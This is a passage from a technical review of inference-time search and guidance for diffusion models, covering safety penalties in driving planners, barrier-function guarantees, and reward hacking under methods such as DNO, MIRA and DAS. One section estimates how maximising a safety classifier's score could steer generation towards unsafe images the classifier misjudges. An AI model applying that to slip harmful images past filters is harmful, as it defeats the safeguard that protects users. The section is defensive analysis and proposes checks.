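| Plan | Progress | Overlap | Score at ρ = 1 | At ρ = 3 | At ρ = 20 | Feasible-first | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.4 m | **0.79** | 0.47 | −2.25 | Third | Discarded |
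| Medium | 0.75 | 0.1 m | 0.74 | **0.72** | 0.55 | Second | Discarded |
| Slow | 0.60 | None | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** | First | Kept |

At ρ = 1, the fast plan scores highest despite the collision. Tripling ρ only replaces a serious collision with a minor one, because squaring makes the penalty on small overlaps very small. If each metre of overlap v adds k units of progress, then kv − ρv² is highest at v = k/(2ρ), which is above zero for every finite ρ, so raising ρ shrinks the collision without eliminating it. A penalty of ρv, without the square, eliminates it once ρ exceeds k, but the user rarely knows k in advance.

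Feasible-first ranking selects the slow plan without a penalty weight. If the search has not yet found the slow plan, the medium plan ranks above the fast one, which moves the search towards safety. This requires a measure of the overlap, because a yes-or-no collision check would leave the two colliding plans tied. Rejecting both would leave the search with nothing to mutate, so it makes sense to use feasible-first ranking during the search and reject any plan that still collides at the end. If no plan passes, a moving car needs a fallback, such as braking, because it can't simply refuse the request as an image service can.

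The nuPlan score comes close to rejection. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) gives it as a product:

score = (product of safety factors) × (weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed and comfort)

A safety violation multiplies a plan's score by zero or by one half. In a search like Diffusion-ES, a plan with a score of zero still has a weight of exp(0) = 1. At τ = 10, a safe plan with a score of 0.6 has about 400 times that weight, so plans derived from it soon make up most of the population. But if every plan in the final population collides, the algorithm still returns one of them.

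A planner with a good average score can still violate a safety limit. In *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026), a new planner improved the collision score on reactive Val14 from 93.0 to 94.0, but its progress score fell from 96.6 to 94.9. Its total score fell from 82.7 to 81.4, so a developer who chose by total score would pick the planner with the worse collision score. *PC-Diffuser* reports that Diffusion Planner collides in 68 Val14 scenarios, about 7% of the set.

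### PhysibleMDM: searching all the noise for a possible movement

*PhysibleMDM* (Stölzle, Müller and colleagues, 2026) applies squared penalties to models that generate body movements for animated figures and robots. These movements often look right but are physically impossible because feet sink into the floor or slide, or arms pass through the body. A foot is either touching the ground or not, so the gradient can be uninformative at the moments that matter most.

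PhysibleMDM leaves the generator unchanged and searches over the starting noise and the noise added at later steps. For a humanoid figure, two thirds of a second of movement means searching over 78,840 numbers. The search uses diagonal CMA-ES and scores complete movements. Before each generation, it rescales the noise to mean zero and variance one, which keeps the starting noise on the noise shell. The user must be able to set the noise at every step but needs no backward pass.

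The basic version penalises sliding feet, collisions between body parts and changes in the timing of foot contact. For each frame, a slower version also looks for joint torques and ground forces within the robot's limits that would produce the planned acceleration, and it penalises any remaining difference.

The table gives averages over 100 movement styles. The last column is the share of movements in which a classifier still recognised the intended style.

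| Method | Foot depth below ground | Foot slip | Correct style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.66 mm | 0.185 m/s | 96.0% |
| Best-of-N | 2.03 mm | 0.134 m/s | 95.8% |
| Search over starting noise only | 2.62 mm | 0.182 m/s | 96.2% |
| Gradient descent on all the noise | 2.80 mm | 0.013 m/s | 15.4% |
| PhysibleMDM without rescaling | 0.54 mm | 0.040 m/s | 76.0% |
| PhysibleMDM | 0.68 mm | 0.048 m/s | 87.7% |

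PhysibleMDM and best-of-N both took about 3.8 seconds for each stretch of movement, so comparing them is fair. Searching only the starting noise achieved almost nothing, although it works well for images with a deterministic sampler. This generator adds fresh noise as it goes, and the later noise probably determines much of the detail that the penalties measure. Gradient descent nearly stopped the sliding but destroyed the style.

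The version that checks forces reduced the acceleration error by a median of 89.5% across 11 robot sequences, but it took 75 minutes to optimise 0.6 seconds of movement for a two-footed jump. Stölzle and colleagues then trained controllers to follow the jump. With the optimised movement, errors in body position fell by 16.4%, but the error in the robot's overall position rose by 39.6%.

Some depth and slip remain, so the search only reduces violations, although the paper's title refers to enforcing constraints. Stölzle and colleagues acknowledge that soft penalties don't guarantee feasibility.

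### Barrier functions: a limit that tightens during sampling

If a program can check the limit exactly, rejecting unsafe samples at the end guarantees that every delivered sample is safe, but the generator may never produce a safe one. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) aim to guarantee that it will by correcting the sample at every step.

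Their method needs a barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive when x is safe and negative otherwise. For a robot that should move smoothly, h is 1.5 minus the average squared change between consecutive movements. Random noise almost always breaks such a limit, so the method adds an allowance ε that shrinks to zero by the last step. It then keeps

h(x) + ε ≥ 0

throughout sampling. Suppose the starting noise has h = −8 and the sampler takes four steps. With allowances of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, h must be at least −8 at the start, then −6, −4, −2 and finally 0. If the next step would miss its target, the method adds the smallest push along the gradient of h that corrects it. If every step meets its target, the final sample must be safe.

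The push requires the gradient of h but no backward pass through the generator, because the method evaluates h directly on the unfinished sample. The method therefore suits exact limits that can be restated as a smooth quantity. For example, a yes-or-no collision check, which has no useful gradient, can be replaced with the distance between the two objects.

When a pretrained model controlled a robot arm pushing a block, the original sampler broke the smoothness limit an average of 14 times per episode. The corrected sampler never broke it in 100 episodes and achieved the same task reward of 0.92, but generation took 63 milliseconds instead of 47.

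The proof does not fully cover the program used in these experiments. It assumes that every step meets the condition exactly, but the program calculates the push from a linear approximation of h. Gadginmath and colleagues give no limit on how much the resulting errors can add up. They saw no violations in the final samples, but an operator should still evaluate h on the finished sample, which takes almost no time.

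### BridgeGuard: a proof for an idealised driver

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeGuard*, apply a related idea to collisions. They describe another car by

Γ = (x/a)⁸ + (y/b)⁸ − 1

where x and y are the distances from its centre along its length and width, and a and b are half its length and half its width. A point is inside the car if Γ is negative. The violation is arctan(−Γ) inside the car and zero outside.

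At each denoising step, BridgeGuard estimates the finished path, fits a simple curve to it and bends the curve to reduce any violation of the safety limits. The correction grows stronger towards the end of denoising. It does not change the planned speed, so it can steer the car around an obstacle but cannot make it brake. A real car does not have the exact bounding boxes of other vehicles, so a neural network predicts the violation from sensor data.

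BridgeGuard raised the success rates of two diffusion planners on the 220 simulated routes of Bench2Drive, from 58.2% to 74.1% for DiffusionDrive and from 75.0% to 76.4% for the stronger BridgeDrive. In repeated runs with the same settings, BridgeDrive with BridgeGuard averaged 75.2%, so the second improvement may be due to chance. Both planners still failed on about a quarter of the routes.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that a path ends in the safe set with probability one, but only for an idealised process with infinitely small steps and the exact violation formula. The proof requires the correction to grow without limit near the end, and the planner's own movements to grow more slowly. It also requires the formula's slope to be steep enough where violations are large and not to change abruptly.

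These conditions are hard to meet even with this simple formula. For a car 2 metres wide, the violation is 0.785 at the centre and 0.783 half a metre to the side, so a path through the middle receives almost no correction. The slope also drops abruptly to zero at the car's edge, which, strictly speaking, breaks the last condition. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the weak slope inside obstacles and state that the guarantee does not hold for the learned network and finite steps.

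Even a perfect guarantee would ensure only that a plan satisfies the safety formula, which treats the planner's own car as a point. The training labels add no safety margin, so a path 1.1 metres to the side of the other car's centre counts as safe, although two cars 2 metres wide would overlap by 0.9 metres. The experiments also check only the next half second and assume that other cars keep their velocity.

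### Why a learned image filter does not qualify

The two proofs rest on different technical assumptions, but both need the conditions below. A learned image filter has trouble with each of them.

| Condition | Motion plan | Learned image filter |
|---|---|---|
| The formula describes the real limit | Possible for distance or smoothness | The score imitates people's labels, including their mistakes |
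| The relevant facts are known | Positions and sizes, if sensors and forecasts are right | The pixels are known, but the filter has to infer what they depict |
| The slope leads to safety | Usually true of distance | A verdict has no slope, and a score's slope may lead to unsafe images that pass |
| The sampler can apply the formula to its own numbers | True if the plan consists of positions or movements | Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture, which must first pass through a decoder |

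Gadginmath and colleagues tried CLIP scores and image classifiers as barrier functions, and several attempts failed. The classifiers sometimes confidently rated unsafe images as safe, so the barrier condition held from the start and the method made no correction.

They also tried to fix the exact appearance of part of an image in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method moved the image in the right direction, but the decoded image did not meet the limit. They attribute this to the decoder not being invertible, but a decoded image meets the limit if h is zero or positive for it, whether or not the decoder is invertible. The cause may instead be that the straight-line approximation is too inaccurate for such a complicated decoder, or that no compressed image decodes to exactly the required pixels.

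Someone with a copy of the Stable Diffusion safety checker could build a barrier from its similarity scores and thresholds. Even if every step worked, this would guarantee only that the checker accepts the image. Generating new images until the checker accepts one gives the same guarantee for any image it returns.

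## When search raises the score and ruins the sample

A search that raises the score can make the sample worse. Tang and colleagues show this with a reward that conflicts with the prompt. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a "black duck" and used DNO, their gradient ascent on the noise, to increase the image's brightness, defined as the average value of all its pixels. After about 20 steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white.

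### Shortcuts and drift

Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward has a shortcut, so an image that looks like the model's ordinary output scores high without having the property the user wanted. In the second, the search drifts to samples the model would not normally produce. They place the white duck in the second group.

Drift also occurred in a toy model that generates points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2. The reward was highest at (1.4, 1.4), about 2 from the centre. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring.

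The duck fits both descriptions. A white duck is an ordinary picture, though not for this prompt, and a reward that measures only brightness has an obvious shortcut. The distinction still matters because keeping samples close to the original model can prevent drift, but it can't help if that model's ordinary output already includes bad images that the reward scores too highly.

### DNO's penalty for improbable noise

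Tang and colleagues trace the drift to the noise, which gradient ascent moves to values that random sampling would almost never produce. Their remedy is to subtract from the reward when the noise looks improbable. They cut the noise vector into m pieces of k numbers each (k = 2 worked well) and average the pieces. If a is the length of this average, the probability of getting one at least that long by chance is at most

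p₁ = min(1, 2 · exp(−m · a² / (2k)))

The paper prints a maximum instead of the minimum, which would make the bound useless. A similar bound, p₂, checks whether the numbers vary independently of each other and by the right amount. The search then maximises

r(M(z)) + γ · (average of log p₁ + log p₂ over 100 random shufflings of z)

Suppose a search adds 0.1 to each of the 16,384 starting numbers. The vector's length rises only from 128 to 128.6, so a check of the noise shell would hardly register the change. But a² is now about 0.02 and m is 8,192, so p₁ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The test also flags a vector that repeats the same quarter four times. Such a vector has the usual length but produced a poor image.

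In the main experiment, the prompts asked for black animals while the reward was brightness, or for white animals while the reward was darkness. The penalty slowed the search slightly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, according to CLIP and a second image-text model. Some penalised searches raised the reward legitimately by keeping the animal's colour and making the background pure white or black.

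The effect was smaller for learned preference scores. When Tang and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score without the penalty, HPSv2 and PickScore fell. Adding the penalty prevented this, and the aesthetic score still rose about as fast. They set the penalty's strength, γ, to 1 for brightness and 0.1 for preference scores, and they recommend tuning it for each reward and prompt. To set it properly, a user therefore needs some other way to recognise bad images.

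Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, found the same result with a one-step FLUX model. Without a penalty, HPSv2 and ImageReward fell steadily as the aesthetic score rose, and the images became cartoon-like. Their penalty also uses the noise's frequency spectrum, where regular patterns show up.

To compare penalties, Hwang and colleagues started from a checkerboard instead of noise and optimized it with each penalty to see whether it became random. Penalties on length alone left the checkerboard visible after 10,000 steps. DNO's penalty left some structure, while theirs removed it in about a fiftieth of the time. Their penalty also gave better held-out scores than DNO's in the aesthetic experiment. Even so, they warn that a low penalty does not guarantee that the noise is Gaussian. *NoiseTilt* (2026) makes the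 related point that all such penalties discourage improbable noise without ruling it out.

### MIRA's case against noise penalties

Zhai and colleagues argue that no penalty on the noise is enough, because a tiny change to it can give a very different image. Their proof uses a process with a single number. Each of T steps multiplies the number by θ and adds noise with variance σ². For two starting values a distance d apart, the divergence between the results is

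KL = θ²ᵀ(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ²ᵀ − 1)) · d²

They conclude that the divergence can be arbitrarily large because θ can be. But for a fixed θ above 1, it approaches (θ² − 1)d²/(2σ²) as the number of steps grows. With θ = 1.1 and σ = 1, the limit is only about 0.1 · d². So in this example, close starting values lead to close distributions for any given model.

The argument also doesn't cover DNO's penalty, which applies only when the noise stops looking random. Random vectors can be far apart, so the noise can move far from its starting point without being penalized. The practical conclusion still holds, because earlier adversarial searches found noise that passed statistical tests but produced distorted images.

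Zhai and colleagues' method, MIRA, therefore aims to constrain the images instead. It minimises

−r(x) + β · (S₀ − S)

where S adds up σₜ² · |s(xₜ)|² over the denoising steps. Here s is the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, which can be computed from the network's noise prediction. S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. The difference is meant to approximate an upper bound on the KL divergence between the new and original image distributions.

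The penalty is not a true distance, though. The printed algorithm computes S₀ once and then treats it as a constant, so the search maximises r + βS. If S rises above S₀, the penalty is negative, which a KL divergence cannot be. A completely different image incurs no penalty if its S equals S₀.

The penalty may work because S tends to fall when images go wrong. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, S₀ − S grew steadily under DNO and stayed near zero under MIRA. On a separate measure, DNO's images were at a distance of 0.281 from 900 ordinary images and MIRA's were at 0.063, so MIRA's stayed much closer to the original model's.

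### What the 80.3% win rate means

In a study with 100 volunteers, MIRA's images had an 80.3% win rate against DNO's, with a tie counted as half a win. The images were of animals, generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and optimised for the aesthetic score. The volunteers chose according to their own balance of beauty and faithfulness to the prompt. With SDXL as the model and HPSv2 as the reward, MIRA's win rate over DNO was only 55.75%. On SDXL-Turbo, its win rate was 63.35% against ReNO, another method that uses gradients to optimise noise.

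DNO was easy to beat in the first study because it had optimised the score so heavily. The table shows results for 45 animal prompts. The last two columns report GPT-4o's choices between each method's image and an unsteered one.

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic score | Brightness | Preferred to original, aesthetic | Preferred to original, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.04 | 5.37 | −0.12 | – | – |
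| Best-of-50 | 1.64 | 6.11 | 0.11 | 56% | 76% |
| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 0.95 | 42% | 76% |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 0.81 | 60% | 91% |

GPT-4o preferred unsteered images to those DNO had optimised for aesthetic score. MIRA avoided this mostly by optimising very little. It raised the aesthetic score by 0.28 points, while best-of-50 raised it by 0.74 in a third of the time and also did better on HPSv2 and PickScore. MIRA's 60% (27 of 45 prompts) and best-of-50's 56% (25 of 45) are too close to tell apart. GPT-4o also had instructions to avoid vibrant colours, unnatural lighting and all-white or all-black pictures, which are typical faults of DNO's images.

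The brightness results are stronger evidence for MIRA. The original model rarely produces very bright pictures of black animals, so best-of-50 sampling has few to choose from. MIRA achieved most of DNO's increase in brightness, and GPT-4o picked MIRA's images far more often than DNO's.

MIRA backpropagates through the whole sampler, so it needs the generator's weights. The basic version also needs the reward's gradient. MIRA used about 9 GB of memory.

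### MIRA-DPO for rewards without a gradient

MIRA-DPO replaces the reward's gradient with comparisons. It takes its name from Direct Preference Optimization, a way of training models on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. At each step it generates images from two noise vectors, and the reward decides which one wins. The method then changes both vectors to reduce

−log σ(β · (D_winner − D_loser))

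where D = S₀ − S and σ is the logistic function. The comparison works with a closed judge, but the update still needs the generator's weights.

Oddly, reducing the formula's value increases D for the winner, which is the drift that MIRA penalises, and decreases D for the loser. The reward determines only which vector is the winner and which is the loser. The update does not indicate how to change an image to raise its reward. A search for small files and a search for large ones would both increase the winner's D.

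Zhai and colleagues illustrate MIRA-DPO on reducing JPEG size with two prompts, a blue pig and a yellow rabbit. DNO's images became nearly blank within 50 steps, while MIRA-DPO's still showed the animals. Tang and colleagues had presented the same two animals as successes for Hybrid-2, their best method for rewards without a derivative. Two prompts are too few to be conclusive, and rewarding larger files instead would help test whether MIRA-DPO follows the reward.

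### Is search without gradients safer?

Best-of-N search is arguably less likely to ruin samples than gradient ascent. It can only choose among images that the original model made, so it can make an image at most N times as likely as before, a limit that gradient ascent does not have. For example, if one image in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than every good one, best-of-240 returns such an image 2.4% of the time.

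Restricting the search can help too. Ye and colleagues use an evolution strategy that changes only the coarse pattern of the noise, and they argue that it cannot reach the fine, barely visible patterns that gradient methods exploit. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in fine-tuning partly to the brittle gradients of reward models, which would not affect a method that uses only scores.

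A search can raise the score and ruin the sample even without a gradient. PGPE, an evolution strategy, produced nearly blank images. DNO's blank pig must also have come from reward values, since JPEG size has no gradient. Reinforcement learning works from reward values too, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports unrealistic artifacts with high scores for every type of reward it examined. Adding a reward model that detects artifacts reduced the problem.

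Best-of-N also protects less as N grows. In the example, drawing 10,000 samples instead of 240 raises the chance of returning the bad image from 2.4% to 63%. Evolutionary search lacks even this limited protection, because it can move to noise that random draws would almost never reach.

The fairest comparison would stop both kinds of search at the same score and then compare the images' quality. The comparison of DNO with best-of-50 doesn't do this, and neither does the evidence for the claim that Demon resists reward hacking. Gradient-free methods may look safer mainly because they haven't raised the score as much.

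### DAS: sampling instead of maximising

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, avoid maximising the reward at all. Their method, DAS, tries to sample from the target p* instead. Like Feynman-Kac steering, it develops several unfinished samples at once and copies the promising ones. At each step it does the following:

1. Propose the next version of every sample, pushed along the gradient of the reward of its clean estimate.
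2. Score the new clean estimates.
3. Compare how likely each step was under the original model and under the pushed one.
4. Draw the next set of samples at random, using weights that combine both results.

The weight is

w = (p / m) · exp((b′r′ − br) / λ)

where p and m are the step's probability densities under the original and the pushed model, and r and r′ are the predicted rewards before and after it. The number b grows from 0 to 1 during sampling, so the reward matters little while the estimates are still poor.

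Suppose λ is 0.2 and b rises from 0.4 to 0.5. One sample's predicted reward rises from 1.0 to 1.2, but the push made its step four times as likely as it would be without the push, so its weight is e¹/4, or 0.68. Another sample's reward stays at 1.0, and its step is equally likely with or without the push, so its weight is e^0.5, or 1.65. DAS favours the second sample because the division by four outweighs the first sample's higher reward.

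This correction matters even when the reward is perfect. *Are we really tilting?* shows that scoring the clean estimate, instead of averaging over the possible finished samples, can itself cause reward hacking. For example, if the reward is −(x − a)², the possible finished samples have variance 1, and λ = 1, the correct push is a third as strong as the one computed from the clean estimate. With enough samples, DAS's weights correct such errors.

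On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS matched or beat fine-tuning on the aesthetic score and PickScore. It did not optimise HPSv2 or ImageReward, but its scores on both stayed about as high as those of gentler guidance methods, and its images stayed about as varied. In an outside comparison, Zhai and colleagues gave DAS and MIRA equal time. GPT-4o chose DAS on 28 of 45 prompts when the aesthetic score was the reward. When brightness was the reward, it chose MIRA on 36, perhaps because DAS stays closer to what the diffusion model normally makes.

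DAS uses the reward's gradient to make its proposals. If no gradient is available, a user can propose the model's ordinary steps instead, so that p/m is always 1. The method then becomes a form of Feynman-Kac steering, with the same target but no gradient to guide proposals toward it. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also targets p* and doesn't require a differentiable reward, because it uses rejection sampling at each denoising step.

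None of this corrects a faulty reward, since p* also favours bad images that the reward scores too highly. A larger λ limits the damage but also reduces the benefit.

### Maximising a safety filter's approval

The same problem could make a safety filter less reliable. Plain retrying only lets through unsafe images that the filter happens to misjudge, whereas a search that maximises the filter's score might steer generation towards them.

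Suppose 30% of a prompt's images are unsafe. The filter catches nearly all of them, but one image in 1,000 is unsafe and scores higher than any safe image. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the filter accepts every safe image.

| How the user chooses an image | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Retry until the filter accepts | 0.14% |
| Highest score of 10 | 1% |
| Highest score of 240 | 21% |
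| Highest score of 1,000 | 63% |

Whether choosing the highest-scoring image is safer than retrying depends on which images get the highest scores. If unsafe images get only mediocre scores, and a few barely pass the threshold, choosing the highest score would be safer. A user usually can't tell whether this is true, because unsafe images with very high scores are rare in ordinary tests.

Sampling from p* carries less risk than maximising. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes a version of DAS with the reward log(1 − g(x)), where g can be read as a classifier's probability that the image is of the unwanted kind. Sampling with this reward multiplies each image's probability by 1 − g(x). If the safe images above have g = 0.05 and the deceptive ones have g = 0, the deceptive ones gain only about 5% relative to the safe ones,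 and their share rises from 0.14% to 0.15%.

There is little direct evidence that search exploits errors in safety filters. None of the studies by Tang, Zhai, Jajal, Schweiger and their colleagues tested a safety filter. Most of the evidence comes from searches on brightness, file size and preference scores, which found high-scoring samples without the intended quality. Gadginmath and colleagues found that classifiers confidently rated some unsafe images as safe, but they did not measure whether a stronger search finds more of them.

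The most relevant direct test suggests the opposite. Na and colleagues steered generators by a safety score, and GPT-4o, which was not used in the steering, classified far more of the images as safe. Moderate steering by a safety score can therefore work, but it is unknown how strong the steering can get before the filter's mistakes outweigh the benefit.

Until someone measures this, it is safer to treat the filter as a threshold. If the search needs the underlying score to make progress, it can stop at the first image that passes by a reasonable margin instead of looking for the one with the best score.

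### Checks a user can run

The most useful check is a second evaluator that the search doesn't use. Tang, Hwang and Kim's groups all used one, and it showed when a rising score no longer meant a better image. The second evaluator should differ substantially from the first. The aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore are all built on CLIP-type models, so they may share blind spots. When the objective is brightness, the evaluator has to check the image against the prompt, since a picture of a white duck may be attractive even if it doesn't match what the prompt asked for.

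In the safety example, suppose the second filter misses 5% of unsafe images and blocks 10% of safe ones, independently of the first. It would reduce the unsafe share of the best-of-240 winners from 21% to about 1.5%. If both filters miss the same images, the second would remove almost none of the unsafe winners. The second filter also stops being a check once the search maximises its score too.

A cap on evaluations limits how far the search goes. Users can set it by running a few searches, saving the best image at regular intervals and finding where the second judge's score begins to fall. For the black duck, 20 gradient steps were too many. Users have to set the cap separately for each method, because 20 gradient steps can change an image far more than 20 random draws. The final test should use different prompts from those used to set the cap.

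Someone should also compare the winning images with their prompts and with an unsteered image from the same model. This takes one comparison per search and would have caught the white duck, the blank pig and the aesthetic images that GPT-4o rated lower than the originals. It works less well for shortcuts that leave an image looking normal, such as a forged document that the reviewer doesn't recognise as harmful. Reviewers should see some winners that both judges rated highly, because an image that both wrongly rate highly will never appear among the rejected ones.
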